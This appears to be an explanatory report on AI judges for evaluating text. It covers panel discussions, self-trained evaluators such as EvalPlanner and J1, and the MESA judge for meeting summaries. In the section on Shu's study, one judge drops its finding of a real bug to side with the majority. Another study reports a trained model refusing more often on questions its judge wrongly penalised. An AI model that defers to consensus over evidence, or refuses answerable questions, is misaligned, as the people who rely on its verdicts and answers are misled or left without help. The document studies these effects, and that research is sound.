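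Another experiment suggests that the choice of critic matters. It used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. With a PINE model as the critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% to 83.1% over three rounds. Adding the PINE model's judgment to those a reviewer read brought no clear benefit, and reviewers selected it less often than they would have by chance. The PINE model was older than the others, which may have made its explanations less convincing.

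That failure shows the main weakness of reviewing models, often called meta-judges. A reviewer has to recognise the best judgment, but it may share the other judges' blind spots. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a system that improved precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench. It does this by discarding judgments that score below a threshold, which raises the average quality of those that remain, but someone still has to decide what to do with the texts whose judgments were discarded.

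### How discussion removes disagreement

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) follows a panel from round to round in more detail than the other studies. Its judges assessed computer code, not prose. Running a full set of tests shows whether a program works, so the correct verdict doesn't depend on human raters.

Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judged 600 short programs as correct or incorrect. They first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts in random order, with the judges' names hidden and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then decided again. The table covers the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave a usable verdict in every round.

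| Round | Unanimous votes | Individual verdicts that changed | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

One round of discussion nearly eliminated disagreement, but the majority verdict was correct on only two more programs, a gain of less than one percentage point. The individual judges probably became more accurate, because dissenters mostly joined a majority that was usually right. But the panel already had this benefit from voting, without discussion.

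Across 323 programs, leaving out ties, Shu found that 96.3% of the verdicts changed in the first round moved towards the majority of the other judges. This is consistent with conformity, but with only two possible verdicts, a dissenter that changes its verdict for any reason will join the majority. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) provides earlier evidence that models conform. A small Llama model's accuracy fell significantly when the other participants all gave the same answer, but hardly changed when their answers varied.

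#### What caused the agreement

To find the cause, Shu repeated the first round under three other conditions. In one, the judges carefully looked again without seeing any verdicts. In another, they saw the real verdicts but no reasoning. In the third, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the program. The results below cover the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition.

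| Condition | Unanimous votes | Share of the full discussion's increase |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 43.2% | – |
| Second look without other verdicts | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full discussion | 93.9% | 100% |

Four fifths of the increase in agreement occurred when the judges looked again, so much of the original disagreement was unstable and disappeared without good arguments or social pressure. Seeing the real verdicts added six points, and seeing the reasons added another 4.3. That last gain may not be due to persuasion alone, because the reasons also made the prompt longer.

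When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes still moved towards the majority shown. This suggests that judges follow whatever verdicts they see, but the test doesn't fully isolate that effect. The random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time, to match the judges' real votes, so the majority shown was usually "correct". Most of the programs were correct too, so some judges would probably have changed to "correct" on a second look anyway.

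In one discussion, a judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection, citing the majority vote rather than the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

#### What happened to the warning signs

Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of these cases. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Checking only the verdicts on which judges disagreed would therefore have missed all 22 errors.

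How much this loss matters depends on how useful the disagreement was. A split vote was only a weak sign of error, since the majority was wrong in 9.1% of split votes and 7.0% of unanimous ones. Shu emphasises that two thirds of the errors came with a split vote, but about 60% of all votes were split. A 4–3 vote was a stronger sign. Among all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others.

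Shu also tested an outside check, a program that ran a fixed fifth of the tests for each piece of code. Its result replaced each judge's vote in turn, which can change the panel's decision only if the vote is 4–3. Before the discussion, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the decision, all for the better. After each round of discussion, none did. A drop was to be expected, since discussion had removed nearly all the 4–3 votes. The eight changes came from only two pieces of code, so the experiment doesn't show that the check would be very valuable before a discussion, only that using it this way made no difference afterwards.

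Shu's results also come mostly from fairly easy programs. A program dropped out of the study whenever a judge's answer didn't contain a readable verdict, and only 323 of the 600 were left after the first round. Of the programs that dropped out, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The initial majority was right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others. The study therefore gives little evidence about how discussion affects hard cases, where a panel has the most to gain.

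One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 cases lost in the first round. The result was similar without that judge, as unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but this analysis covered only 298 programs. Agreement rose similarly in two repeat runs and in a smaller test on maths problems.

### When discussion could still help

Discussion has produced large gains on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) asked teams of models to work out which characters in a puzzle always tell the truth, which always lie and which one may do either. The teams completely solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before discussion and 69% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%.

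These gains suggest that discussion can sometimes beat a vote, because the first figure in each pair already came from a vote. The gains may partly come from the extra time spent on each character, since the study had no condition in which each model reconsidered its answers alone. The puzzles also suit discussion unusually well, because once one model points out that two statements contradict each other, the others can check the contradiction.

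Even there, a good argument often failed to persuade a wrong majority. When most of the team was wrong, two of the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, reached the right answer in 34% and 30% of cases. In one of its teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases. Discussion therefore needs judges strong enough to recognise valid evidence when they are outnumbered.

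#### Different information

An error in a summary can be as easy to verify as a contradiction in a puzzle. Suppose a summary says that Ben moved the launch, when the transcript shows that Anna did. The transcript is long, so three judges each read a third of it, and only one sees the passage about the move. The other two have no reason to object to the sentence, so a vote would pass it by two to one. In a discussion, the judge with the relevant passage could quote it, and the others could check the name. None of these studies divided a source between judges this way, so the benefit remains untested.

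#### Different roles

Roles can make judges look for different things even when they all have the same information. ChatEval's gain disappeared without roles, and Choi and colleagues found a hint of the same effect on medical questions. When the copies had roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best discussion scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On school maths, the copies also had different roles, but the vote scored higher than discussion, at 93.7% to 89.0%. For summaries, it would make sense to give each judge one type of error to look for, such as wrong names or omissions. MESA, the judge for meeting summaries in section 8, combines separate checks for each error type with a discussion step.

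#### A check before the discussion

Shu's results give a practical reason to record the judges' first verdicts and run any outside check before the judges see one another's answers or even reconsider their own. For a meeting summary, the check could be a search of the transcript for the person who announced each decision. Checking should start with the narrow votes, since they are the most likely to be wrong.

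Checking only the split votes would still miss the errors that all the judges share. To find these, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's judges are likely to overlook the same false claims. It then checks the riskiest "accept" verdicts against source documents, even if the judges agree. A team without such an estimate could at least check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to see how often its judges are wrong together.

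## Can a judge be improved by training on its own judgments?

Votes and discussions use the judges as they are, but developers can also try to change the judge itself. Terms such as "feedback" and "self-improvement" are used for two very different ways of doing this.

A judge can be improved by changing either the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, or only its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on new examples, which in self-training are judgments the model wrote itself. MESA, which judges meeting summaries, instead adds a written report of the judge's past mistakes to the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar loop that, over six rounds, compared a judge's scores with those of experts, analysed the mismatches and rewrote the prompt. Neither MESA nor this loop changes the model, so with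 the old prompt the judge would score as it did before.

A report of past mistakes also requires someone to identify them, usually by collecting human ratings. Self-training is attractive mainly because it may not need human ratings.

### How the training loop works

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to choose the better of two answers. To select good judgments for training, they had to know which answer was better. They therefore built pairs in which one answer was worse by design. An invented pair shows the steps:

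1. A user pastes in the transcript of the meeting about the app and writes, "Summarise what the team decided."
2. A model answers, "Anna moved the launch from 3 March to 14 April." It then writes a related but different instruction, such as "Summarise the problems the team discussed", and answers that one well: "The payment tests keep failing, and Ben objects to a delay." The second text becomes the worse answer to the original instruction.
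3. The judge sees the original instruction and both answers in random order. It writes 15 judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict. Suppose that 11 choose the answer about Anna and four choose the other.
4. A program discards the four wrong judgments and picks one of the 11 right ones at random. If all 15 were wrong, it would drop the pair.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model to reproduce the selected judgments from thousands of such pairs.
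6. The new model judges the pairs again, and the researchers use its judgments to train a fresh copy of the original Llama. A better judge gets more pairs right, so the training set can grow from round to round.

Wang and colleagues took the instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, selecting 20,582 that called for reasoning. Another model, Mixtral, wrote the pairs and the judgments for the first round, so the training did not rely entirely on the judge's own output.

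### Gains on RewardBench and other tests

RewardBench, the collection of about 3,000 pairs described in section 5, covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer labelled better.

| Stage | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
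| Round 1 | 83.9% | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 97.2% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |

The overall score rose by 12.9 percentage points, but 8.5 of those came in round 1, when the model was learning from Mixtral's judgments. Training on its own judgments, from round 2 on, added the other 4.4. A majority vote over 32 judgments brought the final score to 88.7%, compared with 84.3% for a GPT-4 model from the same period.

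The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, though in round 4 it was slightly below its starting point. On HelpSteer2, a collection of answers people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### What a judge can learn from a built pair

The researchers label each pair according to how they built it, so the judge learns to detect the kinds of difference they can build. In the invented pair, the worse answer is fluent and true, and its only fault is that it answers a different question. A judge can detect that without checking any names against the transcript. Training on thousands of such pairs might make a judge better at detecting that a summary does not address the request, but it gives the judge little practice at detecting that a summary wrongly credits Ben with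 the decision.

Results with other training pairs partly support this. Wang and colleagues trained separate judges on four kinds of pair, for one round each. Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems raised the reasoning score most, from 78.5% to 83.0%. Only the pairs built from reasoning instructions improved the score on harder chat. But the safety score rose by at least 10 points with every kind of pair, so some of what the judges learned was more general.

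The trained judge's score also depended on how the worse answer was produced. It scored 83.8% on RewardBench when the worse answer was a good response to an altered instruction, and 80.7% when the researchers simply asked a model to write a bad answer. Deliberately bad answers may be too easy to recognise.

Another weakness is that the filter checks the verdict but not the explanation. Suppose a judge can't tell the two answers apart and guesses. The probability that at least one of its 15 verdicts is right is

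$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.99997$$

The pair would almost certainly stay in the training set, along with the explanation the judge made up for its lucky guess. Real judges don't guess independently each time, but they can be right for a bad reason. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge with a correct verdict had relied on style and overlooked a transcription error.

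### Training judges to reason before the verdict

Later methods kept the built pairs but changed how the judge learns from them. In EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge writes a plan for assessing answers to the instruction before seeing the answers. It then applies the plan to both answers and gives its verdict. For the invented pair, a good plan might be to list the decisions in the transcript and check who made each one.

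For each pair of answers, the judge writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The Self-Taught Evaluator learns only from right judgments, but EvalPlanner also learns from wrong ones through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes judgments with the right verdict more probable and the others less so. In a small experiment with 2,500 maths problems, training the judge to imitate right judgments raised its RewardBench score from 84.0% to 86.8%, and adding DPO raised it to 90.5%.

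Repeating the process with an updated judge also helped more than adding data. After a single round of DPO, the judge scored 92.3% with 5,000 pairs and 92.5% with 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs into two rounds, with the improved judge writing the judgments for the second, raised the score to 93.9%.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on the same 22,000 pairs. The model writes several judgments of each pair and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. Training favours the judgments that scored above the group's average. The current version of the model always writes the judgments, so it learns from its latest mistakes, whereas EvalPlanner collects its judgments before each round.

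The table compares both methods with Llama 3.3 70B, the model they start from, and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model that also reasons before it answers. PPE is a large collection with separate tests for human preferences and correctness.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
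| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| RM-Bench (subtle differences in content) | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 68.9% |
| FollowBenchEval (detailed instructions), right in both orders | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 71.7% |

Training made the judges better at recognising correct answers but hardly changed their agreement with human preferences. This fits the training data, which contains little information about taste because the maths pairs have a provably right answer and the others test whether an answer follows the instruction.

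High RewardBench scores can also be misleading, because judges with similar scores can perform very differently on JudgeBench. In section 5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3% on RewardBench, one point more than J1. On JudgeBench, Opus 4.6 was right in 95.6% of cases, while J1 averaged about 71% over the two answer orders.

Later work has concentrated on the reward. *JudgePanel* (2026) criticises judges fine-tuned on synthetic data, including Self-Taught Evaluators, for memorising patterns instead of reasoning flexibly. It uses several rewards to train one small model to deliberate as a panel would, without the compute needed to run several models. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) objects that a reward for the verdict alone gives every word of a judgment the same credit. If a judge reads the transcript correctly but weighs the criteria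 badly and reaches the wrong verdict, the whole judgment gets a reward of 0, including the correct reading. The paper therefore also trains judges on written reasons why one answer is better.

Other recent judges learn from different labels. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge that can run code. People labelled some of its training pairs, and a program labelled the others by checking the answers against known solutions or testable instructions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges on about 164,000 examples labelled by a "gold-standard" model, so the labels no longer depend on how someone built the pairs. But the judge may copy that model's mistakes.

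### From choosing an answer to finding an error

A judge of meeting summaries is usually given one summary and a transcript, and the summary's only error may be a wrong name. None of the three text-based training studies planted such errors and compared the judge's scores before and after training, so the evidence on whether training helps a judge catch them is indirect.

The results on RM-Bench are the most encouraging, because the two responses in a pair can differ subtly in content while their style favors the worse one. On the hard pairs, Llama 3.1 70B was right in 63.3% of cases, a Self-Taught Evaluator in 72.4%, and an EvalPlanner trained from Llama 3.1 in 81.1%. Training on fairly coarse differences can therefore help a judge detect finer ones, at least when it compares both responses side by side.

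Results are less encouraging on JudgeBench, where the judge must identify the objectively correct answer. Saha and colleagues report 48.3% for a Self-Taught Evaluator and 50.3% for Llama 3.1 without judge training. The comparison is rough because the evaluator may have started from a different Llama model, but it shows no sign of a gain. EvalPlanner gained 8 points when it started from Llama 3.3 and less than one point when it started from Llama 3.1. The same training pairs evidently don't help every model check facts.

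#### Training on planted errors

One remedy is to build pairs of responses that differ by a factual error. Lin and colleagues did this for a judge of image descriptions, starting from Llama 3.2 11B, a small model that reads both images and text. The model described an image and then altered details of the description, such as colours, numbers or positions, while keeping its style and length. It answered each short-answer question 16 times. The most common answer counted as the better one, and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse one. They trained the judge only on those of its own judgments that picked the better response whichever one it saw first.

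After four rounds, the judge's average accuracy on three categories of the VL-RewardBench test rose from 38.3% to 53.8% (the paper's abstract gives 51%). Its accuracy on hallucinations, the category closest to the planted errors, rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. On the safety questions of a second test, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and the training data had contained no harmful content. These results support the idea that a judge learns the differences its training pairs contain.

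On hallucination, however, the trained judge did no better than chance, since guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The untrained judge did much worse than chance, perhaps because it preferred descriptions with more invented detail. Training seems to have removed a harmful bias without yet making the judge a reliable fact checker. GPT-4o scored 67.6% in the same category.

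#### Scoring one text at a time

Wang and colleagues tested only pairwise judging, but a judge can also learn to score single texts without anyone supplying scores. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that gives a single answer a score from 0 to 10. It learns from the same pairs and is rewarded when it gives the better answer the higher score. On PPE's correctness pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version scored the better answer higher 53.8% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the untrained model.

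However, this reward does not depend on how far apart the two scores are. If the corrected summary gets an 8, the judge receives the full reward whether it gives the Ben summary a 2 or a 7.9. This training can teach a judge to penalise an error but not how much to penalise it, so it may still penalise some errors too lightly.

Two newer collections come closer to judging a summary. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges, including fine-tuned ones, on answers that depend on a supplied text. Zhao, Hu and colleagues test and train judges on reasoning about long medical, legal and academic texts in *LRBench and Judge-R1*.

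A simple test could show whether training a judge to catch one kind of error in summaries helps it catch others. Researchers could train a judge on pairs of summaries with wrong names, then give it single summaries with planted omissions, changed dates or harmless edits. The skill would have carried over if the judge flagged more of the new errors than before training, without flagging more of the harmless edits.

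### Does self-training reinforce a judge's biases?

A model trained on its own judgments of which outputs are right can become more confident in its mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found this in models that learned to reason by rewarding their own answers, though they were solving problems rather than judging texts. The reward depended on the model's confidence, so confident mistakes received too much reward and training made the model more likely to repeat them. Combining rewards from several different models reduced the problem and improved results by 6.2% over the best method that used only self-reward.

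Built pairs offer some protection against reinforcing a judge's biases, because the judge's verdict doesn't determine which answer counts as right. But training can still reinforce a bias that happens to favour the right answer. For example, if the better answers in the training set are usually longer, a judge that prefers long answers will often be right, and those judgments will pass the filter. Self-preference is less of a concern, since the same model normally writes both answers in a pair.

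Training a judge on its own judgments can raise its accuracy without reducing its position bias. On HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report the judge's average accuracy over the two orders of each pair of responses, which rose from 65.5% before training to 71.0% after round 5, and the share of pairs it got right in both orders, which rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. A verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one of them, so the share of pairs with such verdicts is twice the difference between the two figures. That share was 18% before training and about 21% after round 5.

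Rewarding consistency directly works better. On PPE's correctness pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed 44.1% of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts. J1's standard training reduced this to 36.8%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order dropped by less than one point. *FairJudge* (2026) applies the same principle to other biases by training on pairs of good and bad judgments chosen to discourage the judge from considering features unrelated to content.

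An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that some wrong labels do little harm. They trained one judge on pairs labelled using the most common of a model's 16 answers, which can be wrong, and another on pairs labelled with the true answers. The judge trained on majority labels did better, by 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images. Majority labels yielded more training examples, which explains part of the advantage, but some of it remained when the two training sets were the same size. The experiment covered only a few rounds with one small model.

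There is stronger evidence that a judge passes its blind spots on to the models it trains. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges rewarded models for their answers to factual questions. Making one judge stricter reduced a model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but also made the model refuse to answer more often. Its refusals were concentrated on the types of question where the judge tended to reject correct answers. A new judge trained on an old judge's verdicts might inherit blind spots in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

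### How much do human ratings add?

Training on human labels gave the judge an early lead on RewardBench, but the lead disappeared after more rounds. Wang and colleagues ran their loop again with HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 human annotations in place of the built pairs. After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6% and the one trained on built pairs scored 83.9%. After four rounds, they scored 87.0% and 87.7%, respectively. The judge trained on human labels still scored higher on reasoning (85.1% against 82.2%). Mixing the two kinds of data brought almost no further gain.

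Human labels also become outdated, because they describe answers from older models. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fine-tuned judges still work on answers from newer models and on unfamiliar questions. Constructed training pairs are easy to replace when the models change.

A small number of human ratings can be useful in another way, by improving the judge's instructions. AutoCalibrate, a method that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) present in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, leaves the model's weights alone:

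1. GPT-4 sees a few texts with expert scores and infers the criteria that the experts seem to have used. For summaries, it does this 60 times with different examples.
2. A program tests each set of criteria on the expert-scored texts and keeps those whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
3. GPT-4 sees cases where its scores differed strongly from the experts' and revises the criteria.
4. The program tests the revised criteria too and selects the best set.

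The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings on three tasks.

| What GPT-4 judged | No criteria | Drafted criteria | Revised criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency, CNN summaries | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.744 |
| Factual consistency, XSum summaries | 0.637 | 0.651 | 0.662 |
| Relevance, NewsRoom summaries | 0.574 | 0.619 | 0.656 |

The gains are modest, but they extend to judging factual errors in summaries, which the self-training studies of text judges did not test. On SummEval, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.493 to 0.529. This is slightly above G-Eval's 0.514 and takes one call to the model, compared with G-Eval's 20.

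Eight to 12 scored examples per prompt were enough to draft good criteria, but the method needs more ratings than that because the program has to compare dozens of drafts. With so many drafts, the top-scoring one will fit the rated texts partly by luck, so a team should measure the final correlation on texts not used in the selection.

Human ratings can also reveal standards that nobody thought to build into a training pair. In one revision, GPT-4 added to its scoring criteria that a summary should not be a list of bullet points, and the correlation between its scores and the human fluency ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64. Ratings could also show how many points to deduct when a summary names the wrong decision-maker, which J1's reward can't. But if none of the rated summaries contains that error, the judge and the experts can't disagree about it, and the revised criteria will probably not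 mention it.

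## Do discussion and feedback together reduce masking in meeting summaries?

In 2024, a group at the University of Göttingen measured which errors in meeting summaries the older metrics mask, and then built MESA, an LLM judge meant to catch them. In the group's tests, combining discussion among copies of a model with a written report of past mistakes worked better than using either alone. The gain was large for repetition and incoherence but small for omissions and hallucinations. The formula for MESA's overall score can also hide an error even when the judge has found it.

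### Which errors the older metrics masked

In the first study, published in April 2024, Kirstein and colleagues used QMSum, a collection of 232 transcripts of product-design meetings, university research meetings, and Welsh and Canadian parliamentary committee sessions. They had five models each summarise 35 of these meetings, for a total of 175 summaries. Three of the models were older summarisers (LED, DialogLED and Pegasus-X) and two were language models (GPT-3.5 and the smaller Zephyr). Four graduate students then recorded which of eight error types each summary contained.

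The researchers correlated these errors with the scores of established metrics, none of which was an LLM judge. About a third of the pairings of metric and error showed masking. LENS, a metric designed for simplified texts, tended to give higher scores to summaries that put events in the wrong order (a correlation of 0.45). BLEU, which measures word overlap, rose with the severity of hallucinations (0.35). So did QuestEval (0.34), which is more surprising because it is supposed to check facts by generating questions from one text and looking for the answers in another. ROUGE-1 fell when a summary left out important information (−0.40), but it hardly changed with the severity of the omission (0.07).

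These correlations are based on only 35 summaries, all written by LED, the only model whose errors the students also rated for severity. At that sample size, a correlation weaker than about 0.33 can't be distinguished from zero at the usual 5% level, so a metric that penalises an error moderately could still show a correlation of zero. Excluding perplexity, where a lower value is better and the sign is hard to interpret, 27 of the 72 correlations with the presence of an error are positive, but only the one for LENS is statistically significant. The BLEU and QuestEval results barely pass the threshold, and about four of the 80 correlations with severity would pass by chance.

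Some errors were also too rare or too common for a useful comparison. Only four of the 35 LED summaries had a wrong reference, the error in the Ben summary, so that correlation compares four summaries with 31. Missing information was so common that only four summaries had none. The study gives good reason not to trust any of these metrics to reveal errors in general, but it is weak evidence that a particular metric misses a particular error.

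The researchers thought an LLM might do better with the guidelines they had written for the human annotators. They developed this idea in MESA, which they presented in November 2024.

### How MESA assesses a summary

MESA uses GPT-4o and considers one error type at a time. When Kirstein and colleagues asked the model about all eight types at once, it sometimes confused the definitions and often gave every type the same score. For each type, MESA goes through three steps, each in a separate call to the model:

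1. **Find.** The model reads the definition of the error, the summary and the transcript, and lists every passage that might contain the error.
2. **Rate.** It decides whether each listed passage really is an error, and rates its severity from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** It rates the effect of this error type on the whole summary from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), and states how confident it is.

When checking the Ben summary for the error type "wrong reference", the model might first list two passages: "Ben decided to move the launch" and "The team reviewed the payment tests", the second because it doesn't say who did the reviewing. In the second step, it would confirm the first passage as an error with a severity of 9 and dismiss the other. In the third, it would give the summary a 5 for wrong references.

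The first prompt requires the model to identify passages in the summary, even when the error type is omission. A missing fact has no passage, so the model has to attach it to a related sentence. MESA also doesn't list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, the remedy that helped with clinical notes in section 4.

#### The discussion

Each step can include a discussion. One copy of GPT-4o writes a draft, such as the list of suspicious passages. Three other copies independently challenge and revise the draft, and a moderator combines their versions into a final answer. The procedure therefore ends with what section 6 calls a review, not a vote.

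Discussion requires five times as many model calls. With eight error types and three steps for each, evaluating a summary takes 24 calls, and replacing every call with a five-call discussion raises that to 120.

The researchers also tried a mixed group of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two smaller models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. It scored much like the GPT-4o-only group, which fits the evidence in section 6 that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The final version of MESA uses only GPT-4o.

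#### The feedback report

The feedback comes from summaries that people have rated. One copy of GPT-4o compares MESA's reasoning with the human raters' reasoning and labels the difference between their scores. The labels range from "no difference" to "major difference", with "critical disagreement" for cases where only MESA or only the raters found an error. Another copy looks for patterns in these comparisons and writes a report for each error type on what MESA should do differently. The report becomes part of MESA's prompt.

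To give an invented example, the judge might read in a report on language errors that it treats every awkward phrase as a serious fault, while people object only when the meaning is unclear. The paper calls this procedure "self-training", although only the prompt changes (see section 7).

### How the overall score hides an error

MESA combines the eight scores into one measure of impact:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\sum_n s_n\, c_n\, i_n}{\sum_n c_n\, i_n}$$

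Here $s_n$ is the score from 0 to 5 for error type $n$, $c_n$ is the model's confidence in that score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $i_n$ is the importance of the error type. The importance is 1.1 for omission, hallucination and irrelevance, 0.9 for repetition, incoherence and language, and 1 for wrong reference and structure. A second formula turns the impact into a quality score from 1 to 10:

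$$\text{quality} = 1 + 9 \times \frac{5 - \text{impact}}{5}$$

Suppose a summary contains a hallucination of the greatest possible severity and no other error, and the model is equally confident in all eight scores. The confidence then cancels out, and the importance values add up to 8:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{5 \times 1.1}{8} \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{quality} = 1 + 9 \times \frac{5 - 0.69}{5} \approx 8.8$$

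The judge has found the error and given it the worst possible score, but the summary still gets 8.8 out of 10 because the average includes seven zeros. The table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| Errors in the summary | Impact | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong reference scored 5 | 0.63 | 8.9 |
| Hallucination scored 5 | 0.69 | 8.8 |
| Hallucination scored 5, with half the confidence of the other scores | 0.37 | 9.3 |
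| Wrong reference and hallucination both scored 5 | 1.31 | 7.6 |
| All eight types scored 1 | 1.00 | 8.2 |

A summary with eight trivial faults scores lower than one with a single disastrous made-up claim. The Ben summary could score 8.9 or 7.6, depending on whether the judge counts the same false sentence under one error type or two. Weighting by confidence makes the scoring worse when the judge's confidence in a serious error is low, because the low confidence raises the summary's score.

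The importance values are much too similar to prevent masking. Hallucination would need an importance of about 8.6, instead of 1.1, to bring the summary with one extreme hallucination down to a 5. A simpler remedy is to show all eight scores, or the worst of them next to the average. A reader who saw "hallucination: 5 out of 5" would know to check the transcript.

### What each component added

Kirstein and colleagues tested MESA on the 170 meeting summaries mentioned in section 1, from the QMSum Mistake collection. Annotators had scored each error type from 0 to 5, with fairly high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79).

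#### The three steps

Splitting the assessment into three steps instead of one improved the detection of every error type and raised average balanced accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Balanced accuracy rose most for hallucination, from 71.0% to 77.6%, but hallucination was still the hardest type to detect. If the judge was equally accurate on faulty and correct summaries, it missed more than a fifth of the summaries with a hallucination and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of those without one.

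Omission had the highest balanced accuracy, at 95.3%, but this is probably weak evidence of how well the judge tells complete summaries from incomplete ones. In the earlier study, 166 of the 175 summaries left out something important. If the share was similar here, only about nine of the 170 summaries had no omission, and half of the balanced accuracy depended on those nine. A different verdict on one of them would have changed the figure by more than five points.

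The researchers published these detection rates only for the version without discussion or feedback. For the other versions, they reported how MESA's scores correlated with the human annotations and how far its average scores were from the human averages.

#### Discussion and feedback

The next table shows the point-biserial correlation between the scores and the presence of an error (see section 3), so a more negative figure is better. G-Eval, the holistic method from section 2, received the transcript and the eight error definitions for this test. The last column is the average over all eight error types.

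| Judge | Omission | Hallucination | Wrong reference | Repetition | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| MESA, three steps only | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| With discussion | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| With feedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| With both | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

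Discussion and feedback each raised the average correlation by about 0.05 when used alone, but together they raised it by 0.16. This may be because discussion produces more objections and the feedback report helps the judge discard the unreasonable ones. Feedback alone helped a little with every error type. With discussion alone, more than half of the average gain came from language errors, and the correlations for repetition and incoherence weakened slightly.

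Most of the improvement over G-Eval came from errors that affect how a summary reads. The correlation between an error's presence and the summary's score went from −0.49 to −0.69 for repetition and from −0.24 to −0.63 for incoherence, but only from −0.13 to −0.27 for omission and from −0.26 to −0.33 for hallucination. A correlation of −0.33 means the presence of a hallucination accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. With 170 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.46 to −0.19, so the small improvement on hallucinations could be due to chance.

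The full system reflected how serious an omission was much better than G-Eval did. The Spearman correlation between its scores and human severity ratings was −0.58, compared with −0.24 for G-Eval. Measuring severity is more useful when nearly every summary leaves something out. For hallucinations, the full system's correlation was only −0.22, slightly weaker than with feedback alone (−0.26) and close to G-Eval's −0.18.

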